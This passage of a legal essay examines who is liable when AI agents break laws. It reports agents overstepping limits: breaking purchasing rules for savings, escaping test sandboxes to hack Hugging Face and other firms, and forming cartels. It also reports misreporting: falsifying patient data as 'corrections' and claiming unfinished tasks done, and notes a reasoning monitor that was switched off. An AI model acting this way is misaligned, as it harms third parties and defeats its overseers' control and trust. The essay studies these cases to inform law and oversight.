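An honest user has a different worry, that the AI agent will break the law while pursuing an ordinary goal. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant that was supposed to watch costs. An employee asked for toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest one with an environmental certificate charged $5,200.

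When the assistant's instructions said that state rules "now" required certified suppliers, ten of the twelve models recommended one every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Only five models still complied every time, and compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%. The fine equalled the saving from breaking the rule, so with an audit unlikely, breaking it saved money on average. Economists had found the same effect in people when a daycare centre began fining late parents and more of them came late.

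Across all versions of the test, average compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. Those averages are hard to interpret because in one version the instructions told the assistant that certification was not mandatory. The effect of time pressure is more worrying. When the notice merely mentioned a regulation and a small fine, and the employee cited a deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Telling the assistant to obey the law whatever the user asked restored one model's compliance to 100%, but the other eleven stayed at 45% or below.

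In 96% of about 6,700 violations, the assistant mentioned the rule while recommending the supplier that broke it. Because the rule and the breach were on the same screen, oversight is easier, but a user who clicks "approve" is in a worse position. Users can't always rely on what an agent reports, though. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents real email accounts and computers for two weeks, and in several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

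The Okamoto assistant only made recommendations, but *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that can act. Each of its 40 invented workplace tasks has a performance target, rules the agent must follow and files it can change. The benchmark has since been updated with models from 2026. In one task, the agent has to invite 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model changed the test results of the other 25 and described this as correcting the data.

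A panel of AI models judged whether each violation was serious and deliberate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious, deliberate violations in 80 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 committed them in 21% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44% and xAI's Grok 4.20 in 63%. Nine of the twelve models committed them in at least a quarter of their runs. Newer models were not reliably better, since the rate for GPT-5.5's predecessor, GPT-5.1, was 6%.

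Li and colleagues worded each task in two ways, one demanding the result ("we must ensure") and the other only mentioning its importance. In the pairs of runs where both versions worked, agents committed violations in 34% of the demanding runs and 29% of the softer ones. Insisting on the result therefore made only a modest difference, far smaller than the difference between models. If experts at a trial reran a user's instruction many times, they would learn at least as much about the model as about the user.

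Some of the most capable models behave well in one test and badly in another. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, fines agents that trade without the required approvals. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 incurred no fines there, while weaker models averaged around 20 violations each. But in another simulation, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* by Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated businesses. Claude Opus 5, competing to earn more than rival models, invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The difference may be because breaking the approval rule cost money in Business Arena, while cheating was profitable in the other simulations.

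These tests deliberately set the goal against the rules, so their rates describe how agents behave when the two conflict. Li and colleagues warn that their rates are not estimates of how often agents misbehave in real use. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that the test is a game. Breaking a rule in a simulation is not a crime. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, distinguishes merely deviant behaviour, behaviour that breaks civil or regulatory rules, and criminal behaviour. Choosing the wrong toner supplier would probably fall into the second group. Agents do cause trouble outside simulations, though, including break-ins at outside organisations in 2026.

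### Whom people blame

If an AI agent breaks the law and the case reaches a jury, ordinary people will decide who was at fault. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described a user whose AI system hacked into bank accounts and asked British and American volunteers to rate the blame of the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100.

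When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking, the user scored 87 out of 100 for blame and the AI 47. When the user had only told it to make money, the user scored 50 and the AI 74. The scores hardly changed in a third version, in which the AI chose the goal as well as the method. The ratings roughly follow the law on who intended the crime, except that a user who gave an innocent instruction still scored 50. Under an anti-hacking law that requires intent, that user is not guilty, and a judge would have to make this very clear to a jury.

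Carro and Lagnado then added a developer who had skipped security testing. Participants saw the developer and the AI as causing the harm about equally. They blamed the user less than before, but blamed the AI no less. A user on trial would therefore have good reason to tell the jury what the developer failed to do.

A court cannot hold an AI system responsible, so Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how jurors reassign the blame they would otherwise give it in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. They asked 199 Americans to divide fault for accidental harm among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. About 36% gave the AI a share at least once. The researchers then told all participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

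Three participants initially gave the same split of fault for a leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The first then gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. The second spread it in proportion to the other shares. The third raised the victim to 25% and the user to 45%, and cut the deployer to 30%. In a state that deducts the victim's share from the damages, the third participant's change would reduce the victim's damages by $15,000 on a $100,000 loss.

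In 73% of the cases where people had blamed the AI, at least some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user. That figure includes people who simply scaled up the other shares, as the second participant did, which seems perfectly fair. Without them, the proportion falls to 27%. Participants filled in a form on their own, with no lawyers or other jurors to persuade them, so real verdicts may differ. But a company that deploys an AI agent may benefit when a jury learns that the software can't be at fault.

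### Who could have seen it coming

A published test can make a risk foreseeable to a company long before an ordinary user hears of it. Suppose an AI agent uses a password it shouldn't in one in every 1,000 tasks. A user who gives it 20 tasks a year has about a 2% chance of this happening that year. A company whose customers give the agent a million tasks a year can expect this to happen about 1,000 times.

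For a negligence claim, it is enough that a reasonable company would have known of the risk and taken more care. Once researchers have published how often models ignore purchasing rules, a firm that puts a model in charge of purchasing would struggle to argue that such a violation was unforeseeable. The claim is weaker when the published test covered a different task, because agents' behaviour varies so much with the setting. In the Li benchmark, agents committed violations in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in 5% of runs on a nearly identical task, preparing a grant application.

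Criminal recklessness requires actual awareness of the risk, so a study that nobody at the company read cannot prove it on its own. The company's own test results are much stronger evidence if the prosecution can show who saw them. Knowledge is harder to prove than recklessness. A construction firm that builds enough towers can be almost certain that a worker will die on one of them, but it is not therefore guilty of knowingly killing him. A deployer that expects 1,000 bad logins a year is in a similar position until it learns of a particular one. But if it stops testing after a bad first result, it starts to look wilfully blind.

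A small shop that rents an AI agent is a deployer, just as a bank is. Nobody would expect the shop's owner to read research papers, but a bank could reasonably be expected to test the agent or ask the developer for its test results. The developer could narrow this gap by telling customers plainly that the agent sometimes logs in with passwords it finds. The warning would help to show that the developer had taken care, but a prosecutor could later use it to show that any customer who had read it was reckless.

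## Who pays when an AI agent causes harm?

Suppose the shop owner's AI agent does more than copy prices. While it is inside the supplier's portal with the leaked password, it also deletes a set of order records that it has classified as temporary files. The supplier wants its money back. All of these figures are invented:

- The supplier loses $200,000, of which $150,000 is the cost of rebuilding the records and $50,000 is profit on orders it couldn't fill.
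- The shop owner trades in her own name and has $30,000 that a court could take from her.
- She has paid the developer $50 a month for the AI agent for the past year. Their contract caps what the developer owes her at the fees she paid in the last twelve months, which is $600.
- The developer has hundreds of millions of dollars.

The owner is the easier of the two to hold liable, but only the developer can pay the whole loss.

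### Was the owner careless?

The supplier's most general claim is negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a recent AI bill quotes the state's rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. Other American states and England have similar rules. The owner of an AI agent could have been careless in choosing, instructing or supervising it.

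The American judge Learned Hand wrote a formula for ordinary care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank. A person is careless if they skip a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Juries rarely make this calculation, but it helps show which precautions the law is likely to require.

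Suppose a reasonable shopkeeper would put the chance of such a disaster at 1 in 10,000 per task. The expected loss is then $200,000 ÷ 10,000 = $20 per task. Reading an hour of activity log might cost the owner $40 of her time, so skipping it was not careless. Adding "don't use anyone else's login" would have taken a few cents' worth of her time, so a court could find her careless for leaving it out, especially since she wrote "whatever it takes" instead.

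If a fellow shopkeeper had warned the owner that the product used passwords it found, a reasonable estimate of the risk might rise to 1 in 100, and the expected loss to $2,000. An hour spent checking the log would be a small burden by comparison. She would therefore probably be liable for negligence, although probably not guilty of hacking.

Even a careless owner may have a defence. Courts in both countries usually refuse to make a stranger pay in negligence for a purely financial loss. So the supplier would have to argue that deleting its records damaged its property, and courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. The supplier might also recover less if it kept no backups.

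Vicarious liability would spare the supplier most of the argument about care. But courts have mostly treated AI agents as tools, not employees, so a judge might reject the comparison to an employee on which this claim depends. A judge might also compare the developer to an independent contractor, such as a courier firm, because the developer runs the software on its own servers. Customers do not usually have to pay for a contractor's carelessness.

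### Can the supplier sue for hacking or breach of contract?

The CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator if the case meets one of several conditions. The usual condition is a loss of at least $5,000, which Amazon had to show against Perplexity, and the supplier lost far more than that. A claim that relies on this condition covers only economic losses. The supplier must also prove what a prosecutor would, but only on the balance of probabilities. It would win against the owner who ordered the login or watched it happen and lose against the other two.

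The developer is very unlikely to be held liable under the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit's view that the user is the one who accesses a website would protect the developer in the western states, unless it controlled the AI agent much more closely than Perplexity did. The CFAA also does not allow private claims for negligent software design.

The supplier can sue the owner for breach of the portal's terms only if she agreed to them, and she never opened an account. But if the login page had a box marked "I agree" and the AI agent ticked it, she may be bound, because American law lets a program make a contract for its user without any human reading the terms. The supplier might have a better contract claim against the customer whose password leaked, if that customer had promised to keep it safe.

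Site owners also write to developers directly. In its letter to Perplexity, Amazon argued that AI agents must act openly when they buy for customers, so that a site can monitor them and restrict any that put customers' data at risk. Such a letter does not create a contract, but it makes it hard for the developer to claim later that the problem was unforeseeable.

### No defence that the AI acted by itself

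In a California civil case, neither defendant could argue that the AI agent caused the deletion autonomously. Since 1 January 2026, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known by its bill number, AB 316, has barred that defense for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system. The bill passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), despite opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group.

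The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It creates no new claim, so the supplier still has to prove negligence or a defect. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The developer can't say "the AI did it", but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected an AI agent to delete a stranger's records, and that the owner's instruction was to blame.

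Those two arguments are similar, and a good lawyer will try to present the banned one as the permitted one. But a supplier that argues about foreseeability would be expected to show what the developer knew, including the developer's own test results. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which Farrar describes, told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and nobody at City Hall had written that answer. Under a rule like California's, that fact alone would not be a defence, and the city would have to explain how it had tested the chatbot.

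### Claims against the developer

Under the Hand formula, it is much easier to find the developer careless than the owner, because a precaution the developer takes once protects every customer. Suppose the developer's customers run a million tasks of this kind a year and 1 in 10,000 ends in disaster. That is 100 disasters and $20 million of harm a year. If a filter that stops the AI agent from entering passwords its user didn't supply would cost $3 million a year, the developer was careless not to build it.

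A person harmed by an AI agent may also be able to sue its maker under product liability law. In most American states, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even to a bystander. The plaintiff normally has to show that the product was unsafe and that a reasonable safer design existed, or that the manufacturer failed to give a proper warning. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, reports that Florida's attorney general has brought a similar claim against OpenAI. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that conduct considered reasonable care today may look negligent once industry standards are more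 settled.

Like negligence, product liability law compensates people for injuries and damaged property, so the supplier would again have to persuade a judge that its order records are property. England's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers property only if it is meant for private use, so an English supplier could not claim under the Act.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the argument about software. It replaces a law from 1985, and it expressly includes software in the definition of a product. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, the date by which member states must have put it into their own law. The maker of a defective product is liable without any proof of carelessness, and several of the rules seem well suited to AI agents:

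- In deciding whether a product is defective, courts consider its ability to keep learning after it reaches the market.
- Once a claimant has shown a plausible case, the developer must hand over relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- Courts also presume a defect, or a causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.
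- A developer can't escape by proving that the defect arose after the sale if it came from a software update under the developer's control.
- A third party's conduct does not reduce what the developer owes the victim. The owner's "whatever it takes" would not lower the bill.
- If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or its representative in the Union.

Developers are still not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may remove this defence in some cases. A developer would struggle to use this defence for an AI agent that breaks rules to reach its goal, because researchers have published tests showing that agents do this.

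The supplier still could not claim under the directive, which compensates only individuals, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. If the AI agent had deleted a stranger's family photographs, the stranger could claim the cost of recovering them. A user whose AI agent sends her savings to a fraudster probably could not claim, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

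Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that an AI agent on the market before 9 December stays under the 1985 rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings it under the new ones. Where no specific safety rule applies, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and increases the danger. A 2027 update that lets a 2025 chatbot spend money would probably qualify. Developers update AI agents so often that few will stay under the old law for long.

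A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to the supplier. The European Commission published it in September 2022 to cover fault-based claims, including claims by businesses. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused the harm, and let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. One of the Parliament's committees called it premature and unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission said it was likely to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). A European business that suffers a loss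 like the supplier's therefore has to rely on the ordinary negligence law of its own country.

### What users agree to

Developers of consumer AI products use their terms to put most of the risk on users. Loyal Agents (2026), a research project on the duties that AI agent companies owe their customers, reviewed the terms for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that all four do this.

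OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users of Dots, its personal AI agents, responsible for the actions the agents take and the content they share on users' behalf, and for any purchases. Users must also oversee the agents in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, including by setting limits and reviewing what the agents do. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) likewise make users responsible for all actions Claude takes, and warn them not to rely on those actions without independently checking them.

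These duties are hard to reconcile with products marketed as needing no supervision. Because they are promises to the developer, the supplier can't enforce them, but it could show them to a jury as evidence of how a careful user behaves.

Two kinds of clause move money. The first is a liability cap, which limits what the developer owes the user:

| Product | Most the developer will owe a user |
|---|---|
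| ChatGPT | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Claude | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Gemini | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |
| Grok | fees paid or $100, whichever is greater |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require one only from users that are businesses or organisations. Anthropic requires one from every user, and it extends to anything arising from the user's use of Claude's actions. Both companies' terms apply only as far as the law allows. OpenAI in turn indemnifies its business customers against claims that the AI's output infringes copyright or other intellectual property, but its service terms contain no such promise for a break-in.

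Some terms favour the user. Meta's AI assistant Muse pays through a checkout service called Link, whose purchase protections cover lost or damaged goods and free returns, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe-powered checkout*. These protections don't cover harm to other people, such as a stranger whose records the assistant has deleted.

### Why the cap does not bind the supplier

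A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The shop owner accepted the $600 cap when she signed up, but the supplier has never dealt with the developer, so it can sue the developer for the full $200,000. Frankfurt Kurnit likewise writes that contracts between developers and the businesses that use their products "do not bind consumers or regulators".

The table shows who ends up with the loss if different claims succeed. Where both defendants are negligent, it assumes the jury puts 60% of the fault on the owner and 40% on the developer.

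| Claim that succeeds | Owner pays | Developer pays | Supplier is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any claim against the owner alone: negligence, vicarious liability, the CFAA or the portal's terms | $30,000 | $0 | $170,000 |
| Negligence by both, where each owes only its own share | $30,000 | $80,000 | $90,000 |
| Negligence by both, where either can be made to pay everything | $30,000 | $170,000 | $0 |
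| Negligence or product liability against the developer alone | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |
| The same, and the developer then enforces an indemnity | $30,000 | $170,000 | $0 |
| None | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |

The second and third rows differ by $90,000, and which rule applies depends on state law. Florida generally uses the second rule, as the Tesla verdict showed, and California uses the third for economic losses like these.

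The cap can still hurt the supplier indirectly. Suppose it sues only the owner and wins $200,000. She could normally ask the developer to contribute its fair share, perhaps $80,000, and the supplier could then collect that from her. With the cap, she would probably get only $600 from the developer. The supplier should therefore sue the developer directly from the start.

Under the indemnity, the owner owes the developer $200,000, even though the court found only the developer liable. In practice, the developer would take her savings and write off the rest. She has a fair chance of defeating the clause, because many American courts won't apply an indemnity to the developer's own negligence unless it clearly says so.

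The cap does apply when the victim is the user. One of the AI agents that Shapira and colleagues tested disabled its own email program to try to keep a secret. If the shop's AI agent did that during the Christmas season and the owner missed $20,000 in orders, her contract would limit what she could recover to $600. OpenAI's terms also exclude claims for lost profits and require private arbitration for most disputes. Under the new European directive, by contrast, no contract can limit what a developer owes an injured person, even if that person is its customer. But the directive wouldn't cover lost orders.

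### Will insurance pay?

Insurance could cover what the owner can't pay for, but insurers are now excluding AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard American policy forms, introduced an optional exclusion this year for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Its parent company, Verisk, defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An AI agent built on a language model fits that definition. The insurer Berkley wrote its own exclusion and labelled it "absolute".

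Insurers do not have to use the standard exclusion, but a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sees more and more of them asking state regulators for permission to use it. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most policyholders haven't checked theirs. Many other policies don't mention AI at all, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) warns that this could lead to disputes over claims. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, wants narrower wording because broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

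The new exclusion may change little for the shop owner, because standard general liability policies already leave out most damage to electronic data. She would need a cyber policy, but an insurer that agreed to cover attacks on the shop may refuse to cover one that came from the shop, particularly if she ordered it. Cyber insurers have spent years defining a hack, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), and AI agents now make that harder. The exclusion would matter more if her AI agent had published something defamatory about the supplier, because general policies usually do cover defamation claims.

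### What damages cannot do

A supplier who wins in court collects nothing if the only defendant has no money. The owner can also file for bankruptcy, which in the United States normally cancels a debt for negligence but not one for wilful and malicious injury. She would owe the debt for years if she had ordered the AI agent to wipe the records, but she could probably clear it within months if she had merely ignored a warning.

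A rich defendant may treat damages as a business expense. For example, a filter might cost a developer $3 million and prevent $20 million of harm each year. Many victims will never find out whose AI agent harmed them, and others won't think a lawsuit is worth the trouble. If victims recover only a tenth of their losses, the developer pays $2 million a year in damages and saves $1 million by leaving the filter out.

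Punitive damages can correct this. If one victim in ten wins, each winner would have to receive ten times its loss, or $200,000 in compensation plus $1.8 million in punitive damages. That nine-to-one ratio is about the most American courts can allow, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation will be constitutional. If only one victim in a hundred wins, the developer still saves money by leaving the filter out.

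A damages award is weak evidence of how blameworthy the defendant was. The supplier loses $200,000 whether the owner ordered the break-in or forgot to add a sentence to her instructions, so the basic award is the same. A settlement, like the one between Uber and Elaine Herzberg's family, is even weaker evidence of blame.

One reply is that compensation and prevention matter more than punishment. The supplier needs its records and money back, but a criminal court that convicted the owner could only order her to repay money she doesn't have. Imprisoning her wouldn't change the software, but $200,000 judgments against the developer, if repeated often enough, would push the developer to add the filter, which would protect other people too. Civil courts can also act on carelessness, which is all that most AI agent accidents involve.

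The reply is persuasive for accidents but much weaker for intentional crimes. Suppose a large retailer's purchasing director orders the same break-in because knowing the supplier's prices is worth $500,000 in the next round of negotiations. The retailer can pay for the supplier's $200,000 loss in full and still come out $300,000 ahead, and the director, who has lost nothing, has an incentive to do it again.

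## Can anyone be prosecuted when no one asked for the crime?

The shop owner told her AI agent to get something from the supplier, but in 2026 AI agents broke into organisations that nobody had mentioned to them. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model it was testing had entered someone else's computers. A person who did the same would almost certainly face charges under the CFAA, according to CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). By early December, no prosecutor had announced charges against anyone.

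### What the companies disclosed

The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July the company was testing how well several of its models could hack. Each of the 898 exercises asked a model to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the exercises on isolated machines with no direct internet access. The models had weaker safeguards than its released models, because the company wanted to see the most they could do. The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident.

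AI agents that were stuck on these exercises got out of their isolated environment, left messages for one another and looked for the answers elsewhere. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. On 10 July one of the agents found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the internet. Over the next few days the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and took a limited amount of private data. They also used exposed logins for accounts on four other services, according to the first disclosure, by OpenAI (2026). The broadcaster KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave their isolated environment.

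Some of the AI agents wrote down doubts as they worked, including one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized". Others refused to take part. No human read these notes at the time. OpenAI has software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, stopped it and contacted law enforcement, according to the legal news site Above the Law. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July.

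Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, the earliest in April, its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that supplied the tests. The models mostly took the real companies to be part of the exercise. One company had the same name as the fictional target.

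The three Claude models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was inside a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself otherwise, then published malicious software that 15 real computers ran within about an hour. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

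Less is public about the other two companies. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for letting a model reach the internet and hack another company, and that Google made a similar disclosure.

### Did anyone intend the break-ins?

This act is easier to attribute than the one in the Perplexity case, where the Ninth Circuit held that the user of an AI agent is the one who accesses a website. OpenAI built the models, gave them their task and ran them on its own machines, so it was the developer, deployer and user at once. A court could well hold that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers.

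But the CFAA also requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI or the other companies is known to have asked for a break-in. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended one. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit in the department, told CyberScoop that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute.

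The companies ordered their models to break into computers, and a prosecutor could argue that this shows they intended hacking. But those computers belonged to the tests, so entering them was authorised. Similarly, a locksmith who tells an apprentice to practise on the shop's own safes does not intend a burglary if the apprentice opens the neighbour's safe instead.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made the opposite case at a Senate hearing in September. He said that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment "containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". Ohm is right that the result would change, because under the US rule any employee's crime can make the company guilty. But the swap adds a guilty human mind that the real events lacked. Even then, OpenAI might have a defence, because the AI agents were cheating on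 OpenAI's own test, and an employee who cheats his employer may not be acting even partly for its benefit.

### Could reckless testing be a crime?

Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, thinks the Justice Department could charge a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish point to the CFAA offence of recklessly causing damage in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026). They think a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI knowingly took a serious risk when it told a very capable model to exploit software, removed its safeguards and left it one indirect connection to the outside world.

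That may well describe recklessness, but even for this offence the access itself must be intentional.

In both cases that Cohen and colleagues cite in support, the defendant chose to send software to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI never chose to send anything to Hugging Face. Robert Morris did not mean to crash thousands of computers in 1988, but he did mean his program to enter them. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia let a car owner's claim go ahead over a remote software update that had caused unintended damage, but Porsche had chosen to send the update to its customers' cars.

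The result is the same in English law. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to recklessly impair a computer, but the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares a careless AI company to someone who keeps a tiger and doesn't lock the cage. The owner didn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but is still responsible. The comparison fits civil law, where people who keep wild animals usually have to pay for the harm the animals do, however careful the keepers were. In criminal law, it depends on what the tiger does. If it kills a neighbour, the owner may be guilty of manslaughter. If it enters the neighbour's house and eats his food, the owner is not guilty of burglary, because burglary, like hacking, requires intent.

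### What officials have done

Kash Patel, the FBI director, called the break-ins "the new frontier" at a congressional hearing in September. He said the bureau should go after people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", not people who lawfully created something that a criminal then altered. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with it who broke criminal law. When Tucker reported these remarks in late September, the FBI had not announced any investigation.

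Patel's description is narrower than the CFAA. A company could build a model for a lawful purpose, discover that it was inside a stranger's network and deliberately leave it there. That would be a crime under the statute, even though nobody created the model to commit one.

Two senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sent OpenAI lists of questions, according to TechSpot. On 3 August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* describes this as the standard first step before a lawsuit. From then on, anyone at OpenAI who deleted logs to hide them from investigators would risk a charge of obstruction, the crime that brought down Arthur Andersen. A prosecutor would not have to show that anyone had intended the hacking. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according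 to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company is a public nuisance and that it broke the Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and misleading the public about safety. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That may be unfair, but it is a weak defence because a danger that every lab has identified is foreseeable.

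The state also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of these incidents as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 (80 × $2,500). If it instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had read a misleading promise about safety, the penalty would be $2.5 billion.

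None of these claims requires proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted a break-in. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). In an Australian criminal case, a culture that tolerated law-breaking could itself count as the company's guilty mind. Australian law is relevant because one of OpenAI's agents also got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An Australian prosecutor would still have to show that a human committed the forbidden act, and might point to the employee who started the test.

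### What changes after the first break-in

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told CyberScoop that only the first company could say it had not known its models might do this. He thinks that after several incidents, another one is at least "knowing". After OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly wrote that the risk "is no longer hypothetical".

Kajunju's argument is strong for negligence. A lab that repeated the July tests without changing anything would find it very hard to show that it had taken reasonable care, and it would probably be reckless as well. But the argument goes too far for the CFAA. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. If the company repeated all its tests with the same faults, it could expect about six more bad runs, but like a deployer that expects some bad logins every year, it would not know of a particular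 one.

Anthropic did not repeat the tests. It stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records.

OpenAI's position is more awkward because it had warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an AI agent using the improvised message system and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage on the company's systems. The security team blocked one of the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected service, and let the tests resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not understand what the agents' messages meant. Bonta alleges that the company ignored obvious signs.

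A prosecutor could try to combine what the two teams knew, as the court did with the staff of the Bank of New England. But the teams together knew only that some models had escaped their isolation, not that they were about to enter Hugging Face.

Suppose an AI lab runs similar tests in 2027, and one of its AI agents gets into a hospital's network. What the staff do next could make the difference:

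- The engineer running the test gets an alert and stops it at once. Nobody is guilty of hacking.
- The engineer reads the alert but lets the test finish because it has cost a lot of money. He is probably guilty from that moment, like a user who reads her AI agent's log and lets it continue. The lab is guilty too, because he was doing his job and wanted the results for his employer.
- The lab had switched off its alerts a month earlier because they kept interrupting tests. Nobody knew about the hospital. A prosecutor could argue wilful blindness, but the CFAA would still require intent.

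Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) likewise suggests that ignoring warnings or disabling safety controls could change the analysis when nobody ordered the hacking.

Labs' safety rules will also produce evidence. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This should prevent harm, but the records will also show who received the alert and what they did. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down each decision to reduce safeguards, the reasons for it and who approved it. Such a record helps defend against a charge of recklessness if the reasons were good, but prosecutors can use it to identify whom to charge if they were bad.

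### Florida's investigation of ChatGPT

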